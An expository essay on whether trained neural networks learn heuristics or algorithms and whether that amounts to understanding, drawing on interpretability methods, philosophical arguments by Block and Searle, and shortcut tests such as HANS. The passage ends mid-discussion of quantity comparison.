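# Heuristics or Understanding: What a Trained Neural Network Has Learned About Its Task

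## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training rather than on instructions a programmer wrote. Networks translate text, play board games and solve mathematical problems, often very well, but researchers disagree about what they have learned that lets them do so. A network that adds correctly may have learned the rule of addition, or it may combine many partial rules that each work for some sums and together give the right answer to most of the sums people try. Networks of these two kinds can get the same score on a test but give different answers to a sum the test left out.

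Which procedure a network runs is an empirical question. Researchers study it from outside, by testing the network on inputs chosen to reveal the procedure, and from inside, by measuring and altering the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Whether running that procedure amounts to understanding the task is a separate and partly philosophical question.

### How a network produces an answer

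Many of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A language model scores every possible next piece of text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for non-experts, sets out the steps. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words (one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four). It then turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines one layer at a time. An activation is a number that a unit inside the network produces for a given input.

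Each layer has two kinds of component, attention and neurons. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, so in "226 − 68 =" information about both numbers can reach the equals sign. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw from. A neuron is a unit whose activation is large for some inputs and small for others. The network multiplies that activation by a fixed list of numbers specific to that neuron and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, or logit, for each possible answer, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

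Training sets the fixed numbers in this machinery, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. They start at random values. The training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The program checks only the output, not the steps in between, so two networks that reach the right outputs by different routes score equally well. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the odd situation that results, in which researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why all that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

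In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every training string satisfied two rules at once or broke both. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets; the other also requires proper nesting, with each closing bracket matching an earlier opening one. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, but this accuracy did not reveal which rule a network followed. When the researchers tested strings such as `())(`, where the counts match but the nesting fails, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group judged a string by its first symbol. Both the number of layers and the random starting values affected which rule a network learned, and no single-layer network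 learned nesting.

### Three ways of being right

A network that answers well might work in any of three ways. It might use a lookup table, which stores inputs with their answers and computes nothing. It might use a bag of heuristics, a collection of many partial rules whose outputs add up to an answer, with no single rule governing them. Or it might run a compact algorithm, one short procedure that is correct on every input of the task.

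One example task is to say which of two different whole numbers from 1 to 999 is larger. A lookup table for this task needs 498,501 entries, one for each pair, and is useless for any other pair. The compact algorithm is the one children learn. The number with more digits is larger. If both have the same number of digits, the larger number is the one with the larger digit in the first place, from the left, where they differ. This works for whole numbers of any length.

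A bag of heuristics can start with a rule as simple as "more digits wins". With a guess whenever the lengths match, this rule is right on only 59% of random pairs, because most pairs consist of two three-digit numbers. Adding "larger first digit wins" for numbers of equal length, and guessing only when the first digits also match, raises accuracy to about 95.5%. Just 44,955 pairs share both length and first digit, and guessing gets half of those right. But if the test includes only those pairs, such as 512 and 587, the same method scores 50%. The scores differ because the input distribution, meaning how often each possible input turns up, has changed. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution used in the test.

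Adding the second digit raises overall accuracy to about 99.6%, but the rule must still guess on 4,050 pairs, such as 512 and 517. Adding the third digit makes the rule exact up to 999. This finished rule can easily be written as votes. The longer number gets 8 points, the one with the larger first digit gets 4, the one with the larger second digit gets 2, and the one with the larger third digit gets 1. The number with the higher total is judged larger. Individual votes are poor guides (first digits alone put 9 above 10), but the total is right for every pair in the range because each vote outweighs all the later ones combined.

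With 5123 and 5127, every vote ties. The compact algorithm then compares the fourth digits, but the bag has no heuristic for them. So a bag of heuristics can become exact on a bounded domain without becoming the general rule. Testing on larger numbers is not enough to expose the difference. A tester has to deliberately choose pairs that share their first three digits, because only about one in a thousand random pairs of four-digit numbers do, and the bag still scores about 99.95% on random pairs.

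The bag and the compact algorithm agree on every input up to 999. Since the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 also follow a pattern, one could fairly call the bag the algorithm written out for three digits. The two differ on longer numbers, because the algorithm repeats one step until the digits run out, while the bag stores each vote separately and would need further training to add a vote for the fourth digit.

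### Two definitions of "heuristic"

Researchers define "heuristic" in two ways, one starting from the task and the other from the network. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, start from the task of deciding which of two measurements is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. They define a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer but that, used alone as a rule, would give the wrong answer for some possible inputs. "Larger numeral wins" qualifies because it picks 110 cm, and "larger unit wins" qualifies because it ranks 1 m above 500 cm. Researchers can list such cues without examining a network's internals, then test which ones best predict its answers. In the models that Sasaki and colleagues tested, such cues predicted the answers better than conversion to a common unit did, though they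 allow that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

In this task, a heuristic can be close to the exact rule. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals favour 110 cm by 1.96 and the units favour 1.2 m by 2, so their sum correctly favours 1.2 m by 0.04. Either cue can fail on its own, but adding their precise sizes gives the exact rule. If the network keeps only the direction of each cue and weights the two equally, the cues cancel and don't determine an answer.

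*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) plots individual neurons' activations against the two numbers in an arithmetic prompt to look for patterns. One neuron activates strongly for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =" (answer 158), and raises the logits of answers in that range. A heuristic in this sense pairs an input pattern with the answers that the neuron promotes. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often contribute an intermediate feature for later layers to use. To check whether a proposed heuristic fits a neuron, an automatic procedure compares the prompts that activate the neuron most with the prompts that the heuristic covers, and accepts the match if the overlap exceeds 60%. The researchers concluded from such neurons that the language models they studied do arithmetic with "neither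 robust algorithms nor memorization".

This second definition requires single neurons to have roles that people can interpret. For some years many researchers doubted that they do, because neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, but that doubt has weakened. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one large language model have a single role or one clearly dominant role, while some mix several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

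A network can meet one definition without meeting the other. If separate neurons supplied the four votes described above, each of those neurons would compute a heuristic, but the network's answers would match the correct rule for all numbers up to 999. Conversely, "larger numeral wins" might help predict a model's answers very well even if no single neuron computes it. Both definitions involve a partial rule, one that gives the right answer on many inputs and a wrong answer or none on others.

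### Methods for looking inside

The bag of heuristics and the algorithm give the same answer for every pair of numbers up to 999, so a researcher who can test only that range has to examine the network's internals to tell which one the network has learned.

The least invasive method is the probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For example, a probe might predict whether the first digits of two numbers match, using the representations of a network that compares the numbers. Its success would show that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. If the probe is large, success may not show even that the information is present. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task itself.

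Researchers ablate part of a network by switching it off, or fixing it at its average value, to see what fails. If ablating a few neurons left the network accurate on 300 and 700 but reduced it to chance on 512 and 587, those neurons would be good candidates for the second-digit vote. Researchers also use ablation to test a proposed circuit, the subset of a network's parts that performs one task. They fix everything outside the circuit at its average and measure faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance as the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, then scale the result so that a network with every part fixed at its average scores 0 and the intact network scores 1.

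In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information lay elsewhere. Patching therefore tests whether a network uses information that a probe can only show it contains.

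Patching has also shown that networks with similar accuracy can differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, where the right continuation is the other name. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. In two of them, patching a single attention head out of 144 switched the answer on more than nine prompts in ten. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest sufficient set the search found had five. The runs may still use the same algorithm, since two heads in one run may share a job that a single head does in another.

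Patching whole units can miss a fact that a network spreads over many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate steps. An automatic search then looks for a set of directions in the space of activations, called a subspace, that might hold one of those steps. The search uses the same kind of gradual adjustment as training. Swapping the subspace's contents between inputs should change the network's answer in the same way that swapping the step's value changes the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps for which the two answers match. Directions matter even in a network with two inner neurons that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are true. The network never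 errs, but it fails swaps of single neurons if each neuron is assumed to store one input. It passes every swap when the axes are rotated by 20 degrees.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a network on a puzzle with four items, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is "true" if *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* are both true or both false. The network solved the puzzle perfectly, and the search found subspaces for the two intermediate comparisons that passed 100% of swaps. However, a perfect score does not by itself show what a subspace encodes. In a second network, which judged whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, the search again reached 100% with a subspace that seemed to encode the relation between the two words. Closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words side by side, not their relation.

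### Procedure and understanding

Even a complete account of a network's procedure would leave the second question open, because whether a system uses an exact algorithm or heuristics does not determine whether it understands. A pocket calculator runs an exact algorithm for multiplication, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. A bookkeeper who understands addition may still reject a total because its last digit is wrong or because it looks ten times too large, even though both checks miss some wrong totals.

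Writing on the subject often conflates the question of which procedure a network uses with the question of whether it understands its task. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, contrast memorization with "true algorithmic comprehension", a phrase that covers both a kind of procedure and a kind of understanding. Their experiments provide evidence about the procedure. A conclusion about comprehension also needs a premise about what understanding requires, such as correct answers in unfamiliar cases or a grasp of why the answers are correct.

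## What philosophers have said understanding requires

The simplest view is that a system understands a task if it correctly answers every question about it. Alan Turing's test for thinking machines encourages that view. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the early 1980s, two philosophers tried to refute the view by describing systems that answer perfectly but, they argued, neither think nor understand.

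### Block's conversation machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from a definition that counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than others, so his argument also bears on understanding.

1. English has a finite number of words, so people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
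2. A large enough team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three and prints the fourth.
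4. This machine would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator typed in that hour, so it satisfies the definition.
5. Yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit it displays belongs to the programmers who wrote its lines.

Block concludes that the right behaviour is not enough, even if it includes every answer the machine would have given to other questions. How the machine gets from a question to its answer also matters.

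The argument depends mostly on step 5. To support it, Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Spectators who discover the method stop thinking he is a genius, though no move on either board has changed. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the conversation machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows this. If he is right, the conversation machine example gives no reason to examine internal processing.

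Block does not require intelligent beings to work as humans do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to imagined Martians whose minds process information quite differently. He denies that his machine is intelligent because its processing lacks "richness", which he suggests may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more, so it is unclear whether a bag of heuristics would qualify as intelligent.

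Block considers a hybrid machine with a smaller table and a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA returned a stock question about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody" in its list. Block expects such tricks to save memory without making the machine any smarter. But ELIZA's tricks ignored most of what the user had typed, whereas a rule such as "more digits wins" uses a fact about the size of whole numbers, so Block's conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

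### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories, including questions whose answers the stories did not state. Given a story in which a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it.

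Searle imagines doing this program's work by hand in Chinese, a language he cannot read. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing that, unknown to him, contain background information, a story and questions about it. He follows a rulebook in English for which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.

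Searle's argument has three premises: running a program consists only of manipulating symbols according to their shapes, the man in the room does all the manipulation the program requires, and he does not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program is not sufficient for understanding Chinese. Because the argument does not depend on what the rules are, he extends it to "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer".

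Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system of man, rulebook, notes and stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some defenders respond that his head would now contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other has only rules about which symbol follows which. He argues that crediting it with understanding because its answers are right assumes the point in dispute.

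Searle's answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no part of him can, including the system he has memorised. That inference fails for many properties (a man's heart may weigh 300 grams, though the man does not), so someone who thinks the system understands can accept Searle's story and reject his conclusion. They still have to explain what makes the system understand, and right answers alone cannot be the explanation.

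In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with a camera and limbs, which gives its symbols causal links to the things they stand for. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before.

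In another reply, which comes closer to neural networks, the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the man open and close valves as the rulebook directs. The system produces answers in Chinese, but he thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand them. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but omits the physical powers by which a brain produces understanding. He allows that other materials might have those powers too, and thinks only empirical research could tell.

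If Block's argument succeeds, two systems that give identical answers can differ in intelligence because of how they produce them, and methods such as ablation and patching supply evidence that no behavioural test can replace. If Searle's argument succeeds, that evidence cannot establish understanding. A network that runs a compact algorithm for addition would follow formal rules, as would a lookup table or a bag of heuristics, and none of them would understand addition by doing so.

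### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine. He considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, with 100 of them used in an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. That is a fair reply if the goal is a definition, but a researcher studying what a particular trained network is doing can rule out anything that could not physically exist.

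A table of sums grows exponentially with the number of digits. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of the sums of any two has 810,000 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. There are 9 × 10^19 twenty-digit numbers, and their table would need about 8 × 10^39 entries. A network with a trillion parameters would have to store about 8 × 10^27 answers in each parameter. Each extra digit multiplies the size of the table by 100, whereas the method taught in school needs just one more column. So a network that reliably adds randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers cannot be looking up the sums, though one that adds only three-digit numbers might be.

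This reasoning excludes complete tables but not bags of heuristics, which can be quite accurate even where a complete table could never exist. Suppose a network chose each digit of a sum by looking only at the two digits in that column and the two in the column to its right. The right-hand pair determines the carry unless it adds up to exactly 9. In that case the carry depends on columns further to the right, and the network guesses that there is none. Fewer than 200,000 small stored cases would cover every column of a twenty-digit sum. The network would get about 95% of digits right, and the whole answer right for about 40% of random pairs. Looking one column further would cut the errors in individual digits roughly tenfold but require about a hundred times as many stored cases.

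Some philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion from size, which Aaronson (2011) reports in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* as a reply to Searle. They say that a giant table would not understand its answers, but that no such table could exist. They argue that to explain how a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. It would mean that two programs could behave identically and yet only one have a mind, because the resources it needed grew only moderately with the length of the conversation. Aaronson draws a more limited conclusion from the table. A finite table could pass Turing's test in principle, so anyone who says a computer could never pass it has to argue from the resources it would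 take.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) objects to the Chinese room on grounds of size. A person could not operate a table of conversations that grew exponentially, and a room that answered much too slowly would not fool anyone. But the man in Searle's room follows the rules of a program for answering questions about stories, not a table of conversations, and Searle intends his argument to cover programs of any size. The objection works against Searle only if one also assumes that a sufficiently compact program would understand, which he denies.

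Block also doubts that premise. He imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, including those in the typing fingers. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its workload need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, because it only computes trajectories, even when the person it simulates is doing philosophy. He is less confident about this case than about the table. He adds that a rule requiring intelligent systems to avoid exponential growth might exclude people, since human minds may only postpone that growth for long enough rather than avoid it.

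### Accounts of what understanding is

For a long time few philosophers tried to say what understanding consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of knowledge often neglected it, and philosophers of science, most notably Carl Hempel, played it down. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding deserved more attention because, unlike knowledge, it is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites his view that to understand is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. For example, a pupil might memorise 27 + 35 = 62 and 27 + 36 = 63 as separate facts, but one who understands addition sees that the second sum must be one larger because one of the numbers added is one larger.

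*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) argues, against Kvanvig and others, that understanding is a kind of knowledge. *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (Grimm, 2014) adds that the primary object of understanding is the relationships in the world that statements describe, rather than the statements themselves. For Grimm, these relationships are above all causal, but they also include more general relationships of possibility and necessity. Someone who grasps them can say what would have happened if things had been different. Activation patching can partly test for this ability in a network. If a researcher changes an intermediate value, such as a carried 1, the later values should change as the rules of addition require.

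Applying Grimm's account to machines raises a question about belief. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* (2026) that philosophers usually take knowledge to involve true belief, and that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. They suggest that other internal representations with the same causal or explanatory content might take the place of beliefs.

Heuristics also raise the question of whether understanding must consist of truths, one of the main disputes in the field according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Some philosophers say it need not, and point to useful fictions in science, such as frictionless planes. Their opponents reply that the inaccurate part of a fiction is not what makes it useful. The rule "larger first digit wins" is false in general but true for numbers of equal length whose first digits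 differ. A philosopher who insists on truth can therefore accept a heuristic that a network applies only where it is true.

For Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, understanding depends on unification, or bringing many facts under few principles. Chen and colleagues explain a view with roots in Kitcher's work, on which a model that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. A lookup table for comparing whole numbers up to 999 unifies nothing, while the four weighted votes described earlier bring every pair under a few rules. Unification comes in degrees, and within this range the votes are far closer to the algorithm than to the table.

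Alison Hills emphasises what a person who understands can do. Someone who understands why a sum comes out as it does can explain it and can reach the right conclusion in a similar case with different numbers. Beckmann and Queloz cite Hills when they count correct answers to untrained inputs as a sign of understanding, but such answers meet only part of her requirement. A network that outputs only sums cannot explain them, however good its procedure. A language model can explain carrying in words, and Hills requires that explanation to be right about addition, which it could be even if the model had reached its own answer another way.

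Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression. Roughly, a person understands a subject to the extent that they can generate a lot of information about it from a compact representation. Chen and colleagues class this as a hybrid account because it concerns both what is inside a system and what the system can do with it. The four votes rank far above the table by this standard, as they do by unification, and fall well behind the algorithm only on longer numbers.

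### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use this tradition to interpret research on the internals of language models. They assume that understanding is a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a system connects. Each tier has its own mechanism.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Its mechanism is a feature, a direction in a model's activation space that represents a particular thing or property. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Only that bridge produced its strongest activations, so the feature did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model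 about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influenced the model's output as well as responding to mentions of the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts about them. A model can store unchanging facts in the fixed numbers that link one feature to another, so that activating the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also activates "in San Francisco". For facts that change from moment to moment, Beckmann and Queloz cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which keeps an internal record of the board and updates it with each move.

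Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Its mechanism is a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs. The main example is a small network that adds numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, and that suddenly began to solve new sums long after it had memorised its training examples. Beckmann and Queloz do not count every general procedure as principled understanding. For example, language models have a circuit called an induction head that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". It works for any words, even random ones, but does not count because it does not connect facts. Beckmann and Queloz also call the adding network's understanding "crystallized", because its circuit stays fixed after training, and distinguish it from the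 "fluid" understanding needed to find a new principle while solving an unfamiliar problem.

Beckmann and Queloz place shallow heuristics below all three tiers, though the boundary is not always clear. The neuron described earlier, which responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, groups thousands of problems by a shared property. That looks something like conceptual understanding, even if it involves no principle of subtraction. It is a further question whether a model that mixes such parts with principled circuits understands its task.

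The scheme also assumes that features and stored boards represent things. Reading information out of a system does not establish this. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's example of a climate model from which a suitable classifier could recover the position of the jet streams, although no one would say that the model understands jet streams. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

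- The internal state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- The system reasons with it in ways familiar from everyday psychology.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It arose through some process of selection.

Probes test the first condition and interventions such as patching test the second, while training is a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models satisfy all five conditions, but leave open whether these models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

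### Does S understand T?

Chen and colleagues leave the choice between these accounts open and propose that anyone who asks whether a machine understands should ask "Does S understand T?" and specify the system S, the target T and the kind of understanding they mean. The system might be a trained network alone, a network with access to a calculator, or a network and a human user together. In these terms, the systems reply to Searle changes S from the man to the man plus his rulebook. The target must be specified just as carefully, because a network might understand the addition of three-digit numbers without understanding addition in general.

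Chen and colleagues then sort the kinds of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or algorithms. On an ability-based account, it means performing well across the right range of cases. To show how these can conflict, they invent two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for particular times. EQUATION calculates the distance as half the gravitational acceleration times the time squared, which ignores air resistance. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the stored measurements include the effect of the air.

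A scientist who equates understanding with test scores will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. One who cares about internal structure will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. Someone who defines understanding as an ability can also prefer EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table, where LOOK-UP has no answer. The first two scientists agree about every result but disagree about whether performance is understanding or only evidence of it. The same ambiguity affects studies of networks. A high score on new sums may be part of understanding, or it may be a reason to expect a certain kind of circuit.

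Both families have difficulties. A representation seems worthless if it doesn't guide behaviour, since we would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapplied it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain. An ability always extends beyond the cases anyone has tested, so a researcher has to decide how far to generalise from a finite set of scores, and examining the network's internals can help with that decision.

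Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that a philosopher might add to either family. The first is causal history. An AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex might have ended up in exactly the same internal state after talking to a different but very similar Alex. If it seems to understand only the Alex it has met, then causal history matters as well as internal state and ability. The second is subjective experience, which seems most plausible as a requirement for understanding things such as grief or love. However, it does not readily explain the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and researchers have no widely accepted way to measure it.

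The table below applies each account to a trained network.

| Account | Evidence that would count in favour of understanding | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processing matters (Block) | Processing richer than retrieval, perhaps general methods of learning or problem solving | Sensible answers, however many |
| No program is sufficient (Searle) | Physical causal powers equivalent to a brain's | Any behaviour, circuit or algorithm |
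| Grasping connections (Kvanvig, Grimm) | Intermediate values that depend on one another as the corresponding facts do, confirmed by patching | Separate facts that a probe can read |
| Unification (Friedman, Kitcher) | One mechanism that handles many kinds of case | A separate rule for each kind of case |
| Explaining and handling new cases (Hills) | Correct answers to unfamiliar inputs, together with correct explanations | High scores on familiar inputs |
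| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | A mechanism far smaller than the list of answers it generates, which the network uses | A small mechanism that plays no part in the answers |
| Conceptual tier (Beckmann and Queloz) | A feature that responds to one thing under many descriptions and changes the output when altered | A feature that only correlates with the thing |
| State-of-the-world tier (Beckmann and Queloz) | Stored links between features, or a tracked situation that guides the output | Likely word sequences without such links |
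| Principled tier (Beckmann and Queloz) | A circuit that computes the answers for a whole class of inputs from a rule connecting them | Memorised examples, or a general copying procedure |
| Added requirement of history (Chen and colleagues) | Training data with a suitable causal link to the target | The right circuit or score without that link |
| Added requirement of experience (Chen and colleagues) | Signs of relevant subjective experience, for which no accepted measure exists | The right circuit or score without experience |

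## Tests on inputs where a shortcut and the rule give different answers

Alison Hills's account, like others that treat understanding as an ability, counts correct answers to unfamiliar inputs in a network's favour. But an unfamiliar input tells researchers little if a shortcut would also get it right. A network that follows "more digits wins" will correctly rank 8,431 above 96 even if that pair never appeared in training. Researchers who want to know which procedure a network follows therefore look for inputs on which the candidate procedures disagree. The method has four steps:

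1. Name a heuristic that the network might have learned, usually one that works for most of its training examples.
2. Build inputs on which the heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. For "larger first digit wins", 9 and 10 would do.
3. Build a matching set on which they agree, with the same vocabulary and format, so that as little else as possible differs.
4. Compare the network's scores on the two sets.

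If each question has two possible answers, a network that follows the rule does well both on questions where the heuristic is right and on questions where it is wrong, while a network that guesses scores about 50% on both sets. A network that follows the heuristic scores near 100% on the first set and near 0% on the second. A score far below chance is therefore more informative than a score at chance, because a network can't be wrong that reliably by guessing.

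### Sentences built from the same words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used this method to study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another. They suspected that networks trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 examples, assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fit this heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the second sentence lacks, so a network could learn a separate rule for words like "not" and otherwise keep the heuristic.

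The researchers built a test called HANS around this heuristic and two narrower versions of it.

| Heuristic: a premise implies... | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" → "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
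| any complete clause or phrase within it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the heuristics are wrong on half of them. It uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs could not explain a failure.

They tested four networks, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the heuristics gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when the heuristics gave the wrong one. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, although earlier research had found that it could tell subjects from objects when matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy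 and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference.

To test this explanation, they retrained the networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs in the style of HANS. All the networks except one that ignores word order then did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score hardly changed. But HANS and the new training pairs used the same sentence patterns, so the networks might have learned only those patterns. The researchers therefore retrained BERT with some patterns left out, then tested it on the missing ones. It handled several of them well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the second sentence. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, probably because its training data still contained many passive sentences that don't imply the second sentence.

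Scale alone did not remove the problem in the next generation of models. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) cites evidence that GPT-2 relied on fallible heuristics even when it learned a task from examples in its prompt rather than from further training. A high HANS score from a more recent model would be hard to interpret, because the test has been public since 2019 and the retraining experiment showed that exposure to similar sentences is enough to raise the score.

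### Quantities that are nearly equal

HANS shows whether a heuristic is right or wrong on a pair, but not how close the decision was. Sasaki and colleagues measured closeness in their comparisons of quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on what they call the quantity margin:

margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*(*u*₁) − log *s*(*u*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numerals, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the units, and *s*(*u*) is the size of a unit relative to a base unit such as the metre. The margin is positive if the first quantity is larger and negative if the second is larger. With base-10 logarithms, a margin of 1 means that the first quantity is ten times the second, and a margin of 0.2 means about 1.6 times. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04, as worked out earlier.

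The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on comparing pairs of lengths or masses, in metric and imperial units. The models had to answer without writing out any working. Qwen3-4B-Base was right every time when one quantity was between 10 and 100 times the other. Its accuracy fell to 92–93% for ratios between about 3 and 10, 87–88% for ratios between about 1.6 and 3, and 75–79% for smaller ratios. All seven models showed the same decline, and it persisted when the researchers changed the prompt or the spelling of the units.

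This decline does not by itself favour heuristics over exact conversion, because a model that converted both quantities to metres with a small random error each time would also fail mostly on close pairs. Among those pairs, random conversion errors should not depend on which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit. If a model instead gives too much weight to one of these cues, it should err towards the side that cue favours.

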